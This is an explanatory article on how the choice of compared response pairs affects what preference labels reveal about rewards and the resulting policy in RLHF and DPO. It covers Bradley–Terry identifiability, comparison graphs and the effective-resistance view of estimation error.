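# Choosing which response pairs to compare when collecting preference data for language models

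## What can a set of comparisons reveal about the policy a developer wants?

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes another, the response. It can give many different responses to the same prompt, each with some probability, and its policy is the full set of these probabilities across all prompts. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text, then on examples of good answers. After that, they usually adjust the policy using people's preferences. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and further training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

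Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on responses from many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person labelling the responses (the annotator) preferred GPT-4's answer. The preference label records only which response won, not how much better it was or whether the annotator cared more about the fact or the caution. But an annotator can make such a judgement quickly, whereas writing the ideal answer would take time and skill. Liu and colleagues also point out that qualities like politeness or harmlessness rarely have a single correct response that someone could write.

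Because each label carries so little information, the choice of which pairs to label matters. Generating responses costs much less than paying people to read them. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 pairs, and a budget may cover labels for only one or two. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes common practice as mechanical, with developers generating a few responses per prompt and having people label either one pair or every pair. Whether another choice would do better depends on what the labels can reveal, and working that out requires a model of how labels are produced.

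### From labels to rewards

The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that is higher the more people prefer the response. The chance that one response beats another then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

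The reward difference is also called the margin. At a margin of 0, the label is equally likely to favor either response. At a margin of 1 the better response wins 73% of the time, at 2 it wins 88%, and at 5 more than 99%. Zermelo introduced this model of win probabilities in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formulated it in 1952, as Han, Luo and Xu recount in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026). Statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams from their matches.

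*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about annotators that the formula requires. Every response has a definite reward, and each annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias, then picks the response that looks higher. Across annotators, the difference between the biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. Using a normal curve instead gives the model Thurstone proposed in 1927, but the logistic version became standard because of its fit and mathematical convenience. The exact shape of the curve is probably the least important assumption. The formula depends mostly on there being a definite reward around which everybody's judgements scatter.

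Labels reveal the size of a margin, the difference in reward between two responses, only if annotators sometimes disagree. If they always picked the response with the higher reward, their labels would reveal just the order of the responses. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that wins 73 times in 100 has a reward about 1 higher than the other response, and one that wins 88 times in 100 has a reward about 2 higher. For a single pair, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the margin under which the observed labels are most probable) is the logarithm of wins over losses.

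### From rewards to a policy

With a reward in hand, a developer could train the model to give the highest-reward response every time. In practice the learned reward has errors in it, and a policy that moves far from its starting point tends to exploit them. So developers hold the new policy $\pi$ near a reference policy $\pi_0$, the model as it stood before preference training. The training objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away:

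$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The developer sets $\beta$, and the smaller it is, the further the policy can move from the reference to increase reward.

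If the model can represent any probabilities whatever, the best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and since a KL divergence is never negative, nothing beats $\pi=\pi^*$. When $r$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the intended policy, the one this whole exercise is meant to reach. The rewritten objective also gives the price of missing it: any other policy falls short by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the intended one.

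A small case, with three responses to one prompt and $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Intended probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing its entries by $Z$ gives the last column. The intended policy scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the unchanged reference policy. A policy that always gave C, the best response, would score only 0.39, because the penalty for moving so far from the reference policy cancels most of the reward.

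The intended policy, as defined here, depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. Raising C's reward from 2 to 5 increases its probability from 0.53 to 0.96 without changing the ranking. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only get the order right, which is true for picking the best of several finished responses but not for determining the intended policy.

### The part of the reward that drops out

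Adding 5 to all three rewards leaves the policy at 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, because each number in the fourth column and $Z$ grow by the same factor, $e^5$ or about 148. The margins also stay the same, so every possible label is exactly as likely as before. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y)+c(x)$, then $c(x)$ cancels by subtraction in the Bradley–Terry formula and by division in the policy. No number of comparisons within a prompt can reveal this per-prompt offset, but the intended policy does not depend on it.

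Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general rule that several rewards may fit even unlimited data equally well, which is harmless as long as they all lead to the same outcome in the intended use. The offset is therefore harmless for training a policy, but not for comparing scores across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such data provide no basis for claiming that a particular poem scored higher than a particular program.

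Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, puts the cancellation to work. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Take logarithms in the closed form, solve for the reward, and it splits into two parts. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's intended probability and its reference probability. The other, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is the same for every response to the prompt, so it vanishes from any margin:

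$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

A developer can therefore compute a margin from two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, without a separate reward model. DPO uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as an implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts $\pi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In the small case, the implicit rewards of A, B and C at the intended policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is the true reward minus $\log Z$, which is 1.03, so the margins between A and B and between B and C are both still 1.

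### The comparison graph

A label comparing responses A and B gives direct evidence about the margin between them. What we can learn from it about a third response, C, depends on which other pairs have labels. A comparison graph shows which pairs these are. Each response is a point, and a line joins two points if annotators have compared those responses. Each line is marked with the number of comparisons.

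Suppose the prompt above had a fourth response, D, and the developer collected ten labels on A and B and ten on B and C. The drawing is then a chain from A to B to C, with a 10 on each line, and no line reaches D. Adding the A–B margin to the B–C margin gives an estimate for A against C, though nobody compared them. The labels give no information about D. A second prompt would have its own cluster of points, and if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, no line joins the clusters. This is why the labels can't determine the per-prompt offset.

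In a typical preference dataset each response appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues note, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons and the comparison graph is mostly isolated pairs. A neural network can therefore generalize from one pair to another only by detecting similarities between their texts.

### Three ways to miss the intended policy

A policy can fall short of the intended policy because the compared pairs do not determine that policy, because there are too few labels, or because the assumed model of preference is wrong. These causes have different remedies, but a developer may have trouble telling them apart.

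A set of comparisons identifies a quantity if unlimited labels on the same pairs would determine it. If annotators compare only A with B, a reward of 2 for C fits their labels exactly as well as a reward of −2, however many labels they give. If training happened to arrive at −2, the policy would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02. Under the true rewards, that policy scores 0.38 and the reference policy scores 0.70, so the developer would have done better not to train. Whether a set of pairs avoids this problem depends on how the comparison graph is connected and on what the reward model assumes about responses outside it.

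Having too few labels is the more familiar problem. B's true lead over A is 1, so B should win 73% of the time, but in ten labels it will win exactly nine about one time in six. The estimated margin is then $\log 9$, or 2.2. A policy built on that estimate gives B 5.4 times as often as A, while the intended policy gives it 1.6 times as often. (B wins all ten about one time in 23, and then the estimate is not finite.) More labels on A and B would fix this problem, but they would not help estimate the missing reward of C.

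When the model of preference is wrong, adding labels makes the estimate converge to the wrong answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that people's preferences can be circular and that annotators can differ in what they value. In such cases there may be no single reward to find. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) used artificial data to separate the error caused by a wrong model from the error caused by too few labels. They built one set of preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another that violated it, arranged so that the fitted rewards should approach the same target in both. The fitted rewards did approach it, but the prediction errors still differed. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8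 percentage points in the set that followed Bradley–Terry, and only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the other.

A related mismatch can arise in DPO even if people's choices follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. The closed form assumes that the model can represent any probabilities, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how severe the mismatch can be, using an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives them equal probability, and the trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the response worth 1 therefore lowers the probability of the response worth 2.

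Suppose the labels are unlimited and error-free, but most of them compare the response worth 1 with the response worth 0. DPO then raises $\theta$ to fit the margin between them. The resulting policy favours the response worth 1 over the response worth 2, and earns less reward on average than the reference policy. If most of the labels had compared the responses worth 1 and 2, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and the policy would have favoured the best response.

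## When do the comparisons determine the reward at all?

The simplest reward model is a table that holds a separate number for each response, so a label on one pair gives no information about any other response. Suppose annotators see four responses to one prompt, but compare only A with B and C with D. After a great many labels, the developer knows that B's reward exceeds A's by 1 and that D's exceeds C's by 1. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change their differences, so we can set A's reward to 0, which makes B's 1. C's reward is then some number $t$ and D's is $t+1$, and every value of $t$ fits the labels equally well.

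The intended policy depends heavily on $t$. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, A and B together get a share of $1/(1+e^t)$ of the probability:

| $t$ | A | B | C | D | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 5% |

Training on these labels still produces a policy, because the fitting procedure supplies a value for $t$. If all rewards in the table start equal, each gradient step raises B by exactly as much as it lowers A, and does the same for D and C. The average reward of each pair therefore stays fixed, and training ends at $t=0$. If the true value is $t=3$, the resulting policy scores 2.12 on the training objective, compared with 2.00 for the reference policy and 2.98 for the intended policy. Training therefore achieves only about an eighth of the possible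 gain, even though both margins were measured perfectly.

Labels on one more pair, such as A and C, are enough to determine $t$. C's margin over A is $t$, so C should beat A half the time if $t=0$ and 95% of the time if $t=3$. Comparing A with D, or B with either C or D, would also work.

The labels determine the difference in reward, or margin, between two responses exactly when a path of compared pairs joins them, because margins add up along a path. If no path joins them, they lie in separate connected components of the graph of compared pairs, and adding a constant to every reward in one component leaves every compared margin unchanged. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can then rank responses from different components against each other. Each newly compared pair merges at most two components,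 so connecting eight responses takes at least seven pairs.

Seven of the 28 pairs suffice only because the Bradley–Terry model reduces the $n(n-1)/2$ separate win probabilities among $n$ items to $n-1$ unknowns (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). If people's preferences are circular, adding margins along a path can give the wrong answer. Consistent with this, Pukdee and colleagues prove that training recovers the true preferences only for pairs that occur in the data.

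### Why one label gives an infinite margin

With unlimited labels, a connected graph determines every margin, but with the limited labels a developer has, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not be finite. Suppose each label is an arrow from winner to loser. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the estimate is finite and unique if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that we can follow arrows from every response to every other. Equivalently, however we split the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If one group never lost to the other, raising all its rewards together would always make the labels more probable, so no finite rewards would maximize their probability.

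A pair with a single label has only one arrow, so it cannot meet Ford's condition on its own. Repeated labels help only when they disagree. At a true margin of 1, two labels agree 61% of the time and five labels all agree 21% of the time. Three responses with one label per pair meet the condition only if the labels form a cycle, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three responses then get the same estimated reward.

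*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes what happens when the condition fails. If chains of wins run both ways between two items, the fitted win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only one way, the probability is exactly 1 for the item at its head. If no chain runs either way, the probability is arbitrary. Suppose A and C each beat B once, and nobody compared A with C. The comparison graph is connected, but these labels don't determine the probability that A beats C, since both have an infinite estimated lead over B.

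Ford's condition is something to check after the labels arrive. Bong and Rinaldo give a way to predict it beforehand for any comparison graph. Weight each line by its share of the labels and by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that one of its two responses wins. Let $\lambda_2$ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, which is larger when the weighted graph is harder to cut in two. For $N$ responses and $n$ labels,

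$$\lambda_2 \ge \frac{2\log N}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{Ford's condition fails}) \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The weight $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when two responses are evenly matched and 0.0066 when their rewards differ by 5. Comparing an excellent response with a terrible one therefore still connects them in the comparison graph, but contributes only about a fortieth as much to keeping the estimate finite as comparing two evenly matched responses.

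The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large rewards. Fang and colleagues note that it guarantees a unique finite estimate whatever the labels, as does a suitable prior in a Bayesian analysis. With one label per pair, though, the penalty determines the size of the margin. If the developer subtracts $\lambda/2$ times the squared margin from the log-likelihood, a single label gives a margin of 0.4, 1.6 or 3.4 when $\lambda$ is 1, 0.1 or 0.01. If the two responses are the only ones possible, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the trained policy then produces the preferred response 60%, 84% or 97% of the time. Early stopping has a similar effect, because without a penalty the margin keeps growing until the developer halts training.

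DPO has the same problem, and there it affects the whole policy. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that at DPO's optimum every fitted margin is infinite, so the losing responses get zero probability. The winning responses need only some positive probability, however small, and the rest can go to responses that no annotator saw. Changing $\beta$ does not help, since it only rescales a margin that is already infinite. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the problem to an oversimplified regulariser in the loss. With the full regulariser, every unseen response has the same probability ratio to the baseline policy. That ratio is an assumption, since those responses still have no labels. The full regulariser also requires a sum over every possible response, which the method has to approximate.

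### How many comparisons a separate reward would need

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on Bradley–Terry, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards where users compare whole models. One leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas a response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one.

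Estimating $N$ separate rewards from randomly chosen pairs takes on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, largely because random choice keeps missing some responses. With 1,000 responses, it takes roughly 3,500 random comparisons before every response has appeared at least once. A deliberate chain would connect them all with 999, and the typical preference dataset would have 500. Sun and colleagues give an upper bound of $N\log^3 N$ for known methods, but Fang and colleagues report later proofs that reduce it to $N\log N$, matching the lower bound. Han and colleagues' guarantee for general comparison graphs allows some pairs to be far more likely than others, as long as the least likely pair has a probability well above $(\log N)^2/N$.

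These counts apply to a single pool in which any two items can be compared. Preference data for language models are usually divided by prompt, and if each prompt has only two responses, a single comparison connects them. But the graph has no line from them to any other response the model could write to the same prompt.

### What shared features add

A usable reward model has to carry information from one text to another. The classical way, which Sun and colleagues credit to Springall in 1973, is to describe each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. The margin is then

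$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = w^\top\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big).$$

Only the weights $w$ are unknown, and each compared pair fixes one linear combination of them. The labels identify all the weights if and only if the feature differences of the compared pairs span the feature space, meaning that every vector in that space is a linear combination of those differences.

Return to the four responses and give each one two features:

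| Response | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 5 |

B differs from A only in having one more unit of accuracy, and its reward is 1 higher, so accuracy has weight 1. D differs from C only in having two more units of length, and its reward is also 1 higher, so length has weight 0.5. C has two more units of each than A, so $t = 2 + 1 = 3$. The graph is still in two pieces, but the two feature differences span the feature space, so they determine the missing margin. The number of pairs needed now depends on the number of features, not the number of responses.

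This works only if the features account for the whole reward. Some statistical models also give each item its own number, which is added to the effect of the features. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) gives the condition for identifying both the item numbers and the feature weights. A matrix that combines the comparison graph with the feature differences must have full column rank, so that no part of the model can reproduce the effect of another. Fang and colleagues explain that a feature that never changes for a given item fails this condition, because the item's own number can absorb its effect. A feature of the comparison itself, such as which response the annotator saw first, can meet the condition if the order varies.

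Even when the features account for the whole reward, the comparisons don't determine the weights in every direction. Any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, which is the per-prompt offset again. Any trait on which the two responses in every pair agree also cancels. For example, if both responses in each pair are equally polite, the labels don't determine the weight on politeness, even if some pairs are polite and others rude.

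There may also be far more features than labels. A language model's internal representation of a text can have thousands of dimensions, and 500 comparisons can span at most 500 of them. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) addresses this by assuming that only a few features affect the outcome. The feature differences then don't have to span every dimension, as long as no small group of features is redundant across the compared pairs. Two features that always change together would still violate this condition.

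A neural network learns its own features, so there is no fixed list to check. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han and colleagues replace the feature difference with the gradient of the margin, which measures how much the margin would change with each network parameter. If a parameter change is at right angles to the gradients of all the compared pairs, the labels cannot be used to detect it, at least if it is small. Their guarantee for DPO requires the available responses to differ in every direction that matters and the sampling design to select pairs that show those differences, so no pairing rule will help if a prompt's candidates are all near-duplicates.

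A large network has too many parameters for the labels to identify them all. This is harmless if every setting that fits the labels gives the same margins on the responses that matter. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with the connectivity degree. For two reward functions the model can represent, they divide the mean squared disagreement over the compared margins by the variance of the functions' difference over test responses. The connectivity degree is the smallest value this ratio can approach over all choices of the two functions. If it is zero, two reward functions can agree arbitrarily closely on every compared pair and still disagree at test time. This happens for a table of separate rewards when the comparison graph is disconnected, and for a weighted sum of features when the feature differences between compared responses don't span the directions in which test responses vary.

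Sun and colleagues prove that a network can learn the reward from sparse pairs if the reward changes smoothly with the text's features. But smoothness alone guarantees only slow learning. With 100 features, and the theorem's two regularity constants set to 2 and 1, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/26}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about 67 million times as many comparisons. Reward models learn much faster in practice, presumably because the rewards people have in mind depend on a few traits that the network already represents.

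### Traits that always vary together

If B instead has accuracy 2 and length 2, and D has accuracy 4 and length 4, the better response in both compared pairs is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The labels then identify only the sum of the two weights, which is 1. The weight could be all on accuracy, all on length, or split between them in any proportion.

The ambiguity is harmless for responses like these four, because every mixture predicts the same margins. It matters for a response E with accuracy 3 and length 1 and a response F with accuracy 1 and length 5. E leads by 2 if only accuracy counts, but F leads by 4 if only length counts. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, a policy choosing between them would pick E with probability 88% in the first case and 2% in the second. Testing the reward model on more pairs from the same source would not expose the problem, but training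 the policy might, since training shifts it towards the highest-scoring responses.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a causal inference problem in which the pair shown is the treatment and the label is the outcome. A standard sufficient condition for measuring a treatment's effect is overlap, meaning that every treatment has some chance of occurring. Whole texts can't realistically meet this condition, because almost none appears twice. The paper therefore requires overlap among the underlying traits instead, so that accurate short responses occur as well as accurate long ones.

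They tested weak overlap on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for several qualities of each response. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then trained reward models on labels from that reward, varying the correlation between the two traits. Accuracy on new pairs was as follows:

| Correlation in training | Same correlation at test | Negative correlation at test |
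|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The drop in the last column, from 64.5% to 57.8%, is the best measure of the harm. The gap between the two columns is already almost 5 points when the training traits are uncorrelated, so part of it has another cause. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary data.

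None of these correlations is perfect, so unlimited labels would still separate the two traits. In a model with two weights, a correlation of $\rho$ between the feature differences multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by about $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The factor is about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.63, 5 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99, so a weight can be identifiable but still take too many labels to estimate well.

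The direct remedy is to add pairs that break the correlation. A pair that differs only in accuracy would complete the span in the example above. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats reward fitting as this kind of regression on differences and adds artificial pairs to the natural ones. A tie also works. If annotators judge a long and a short response equally good, and the two are equally accurate, the weight on length must be zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks ties by how much each would change the model's reliance on unwanted traits. Separating the traits without new pairs is harder. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that it is possible under certain conditions on how the traits vary, but calls the general problem an open challenge.

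Another approach is to choose comparisons based on the reward model's uncertainty. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried this with agents in small grid worlds, comparing recordings of the agents' behaviour (rollouts) instead of responses. In their Lava-Position task, an agent must cross a row of lava through a gap and reach a goal. The goal is usually in the same cell during training but can be elsewhere at test time. A reward model can therefore learn to reward reaching that cell rather than reaching the goal.

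Their method, IMPEC, builds a ranked list of rollouts. It picks the rollout whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, and asks for enough comparisons to place it in the list. It then infers how that rollout compares with all the others there. IMPEC and a baseline that used random pairs each had 600 queries, and IMPEC spent 400 of its own on random pairs. Over five runs, the agents trained with IMPEC earned an average return of 7.2, against 3.5 for the baseline. The resulting comparison graphs also differed:

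| | IMPEC | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 405 | 538 |
| Pairs with a label, including inferred ones | 791 | 594 |
| Clustering (how far rollouts form tight groups) | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| Efficiency (higher when paths are shorter) | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Chen and colleagues say they have no established results linking connectivity to performance, so the better-connected graph may not explain IMPEC's advantage. One of their own checks suggests that it doesn't. In sets of 25 runs, the baseline failed six times, IMPEC twice, and IMPEC without the inferred labels three times. The inferred labels add many lines to the graph, yet removing them made little difference, although there were too few failures to be sure. The reward model here was a network with shared features, so it needed comparisons in which the goal was somewhere unusual. IMPEC may have found more of these simply because the network's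 predictions for them were uncertain.

Annotators' preferences can also be confounded with the pairs they compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. They measured the effect on an extended version of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. In the original dataset, each type of prompt is judged by only one of these two standards. Reward models trained on data with that pattern were just under 55% accurate when tested on the other standard, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data mixed prompts and standards more evenly. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would remove this confounding, but collecting more labels from people who write their own prompts would not.

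Some ambiguities remain whichever pairs are compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who do not read everything carefully, so their labels depend on their attention and default choices as well as on the reward difference. If B beats A 73% of the time, the reward margin could be 1 with full attention or 2 with half. If attention can vary freely from pair to pair, then even without default choices, any rewards that put the compared responses in the right order fit the data perfectly. If annotators also have default choices, any rewards fit. Changing the question instead of the pairs can sometimes help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise labels cannot reveal how the rewards of different responses are correlated, but that asking people to pick the best of three can.

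## How does the shape of the comparison graph affect the error?

A connected comparison graph determines every margin, but with a limited number of labels, the estimates of some margins will be much less precise than others. The difference in precision depends on how many labels each pair has and how the pairs connect in the graph.

If annotators label a single pair $m$ times and one response wins with probability $p$, the variance of the estimated margin is about $1/(m\,p(1-p))$ when $m$ is large. For evenly matched responses, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, so the variance is $4/m$. A hundred labels then give a variance of 0.04, or a standard error of 0.2.

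Now suppose annotators give 100 labels on A and B and 100 on B and C. The estimated margin between A and C is the sum of the two estimated margins, so its variance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If they give another 100 labels on A and C directly, the developer has two independent estimates, with variances of 0.04 and 0.08. The weighted average with the lowest variance gives the direct estimate two thirds of the weight, and its variance is 0.027.

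### Comparisons as resistors

Electrical resistors follow the same arithmetic. As Chen (2023) explains in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, resistances in series add up, and for resistances in parallel the reciprocals add up. So we can treat a line with $m$ labels in the comparison graph as a resistor with resistance $1/m$. The effective resistance between two responses is the resistance of the whole network measured between those two points. When all the comparisons are close to even, the variance of the estimated margin between two responses is 4 times their effective resistance.

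The correspondence also holds for graphs in which paths share lines. Any unbiased linear estimate of the margin between A and C is a weighted sum of the observed margins in which the rewards of all the other responses cancel. The weights therefore form a flow in which one unit leaves A, one unit arrives at C, and as much flows out of every other response as into it. The variance is 4 times the sum over lines of the squared weight divided by $m$. Electric current divides among wires so that this sum is as small as possible, because the sum is also the heat the wires give off. The best weights are therefore the currents, and the smallest variance is proportional to the resistance between A and C.

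For calculations it helps to write the graph as a matrix, called the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the number of labels that involve a response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of labels on a pair. With 10 labels on A and B and 10 on B and C, it is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -10 & 0 \\ -10 & 20 & -10 \\ 0 & -10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For any list of changes $v$ to the rewards,

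$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

If we also multiply each $m_{ij}$ by $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, this sum is the curvature of the log-likelihood, meaning how sharply the fit worsens as the rewards move away from their best values in the direction $v$. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the fit, so one eigenvalue of the Laplacian is always 0. The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the smallest value the sum can take when the changes average zero and their squares add up to 1. If it is small, the developer could move one group of responses up relative to another and the labels would fit almost as well. The effective resistance between responses $i$ and $j$ is

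$$R_{ij} = (e_i - e_j)^\top L^{+} (e_i - e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $L^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $L$ in every direction except the constant one.

*Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) gives this formula for the variance in ordinary experiments, such as field trials where each field has room for only a few crop varieties. The formula is exact for those experiments and a large-sample approximation for Bradley–Terry. Chen proves that, with enough labels, the maximum-likelihood error comes close to the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate.

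In their work on general comparison graphs, Han and colleagues show that the error also includes a bias, which resistance does not capture. In their example, annotators compare each of two responses with the same $N-2$ others, $L$ times per pair, but never compare the two directly. The two have rewards of $\log 2$ and $-\log 2$, and the rest have 0. The estimated margin between the two has a standard error of about $3/\sqrt{(N-2)L}$, and it is also too large by about $3/(4L)$, regardless of $N$. With 10,002 responses and 100 labels per pair, the standard error is 0.003 and the bias is 0.0075. Both are tiny, but a developer who relied on resistance alone would underestimate the error. For less lopsided graphs, Han and colleagues prove that the estimated margin is approximately normal, with variance equal to the effective resistance of the graph weighted by $p(1-p)$.

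### Eight responses and 28 labels

With eight responses and a budget of 28 labels, a developer could have annotators compare every pair once (a round robin) or use the same number of labels on fewer pairs. Fractional numbers of labels per pair in the table are averages.

| Graph | Pairs compared | Labels per pair | Average resistance | Worst resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 28 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
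| Ring, with opposite responses also compared | 12 | 2.3 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Ring | 8 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Star (one response against all the others) | 7 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Two round robins of four, joined by one pair | 13 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Chain | 7 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Four isolated pairs | 4 | 7 | infinite | infinite |

The variance is 4 times the resistance, so the standard error for the two ends of the chain is 2.6, compared with 1 for any pair in the round robin. With so few labels, these figures are rough and the estimates may not be finite. But ten times as many labels on the same graph would divide every variance by ten and leave the ratios between variances unchanged.

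No other way of spending 28 labels has a lower average resistance than the round robin. Bailey and Cameron show that the average depends only on the non-zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian:

$$\bar R = \frac{2}{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\lambda_N}\right).$$

Each label adds 2 to the sum of the eigenvalues, so that sum is 56 for every graph in the table. For a fixed sum, the sum of the reciprocals is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. All seven are 8 in the round robin, while $\lambda_2$ is only 0.61 in the chain.

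The isolated pairs give the most precise estimates of the four margins they measure, with a resistance of 0.14, but no information about the other 24. A developer would get two groups joined by one pair by comparing an old model's responses thoroughly with one another, doing the same for a new model's, and adding a single old–new pair. The joining pair is a bottleneck. Giving it six labels and spreading the other 22 over the remaining pairs reduces the average resistance from 0.56 to 0.45.

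A star results when annotators compare every response with one reference answer. Bailey and Cameron say that scientists tend to prefer such designs because they have been taught to compare every treatment with a control. Even if the developer cares only about how each response compares with the reference, the star is no better than the round robin, because the resistance between the reference and any other response is 0.25 in both. A mixture of the two designs lowers this resistance to about 0.20 if each of the seven other responses gets two labels against the reference, and the remaining 14 labels go to pairs among the seven so that each response appears in four of them.

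### More responses

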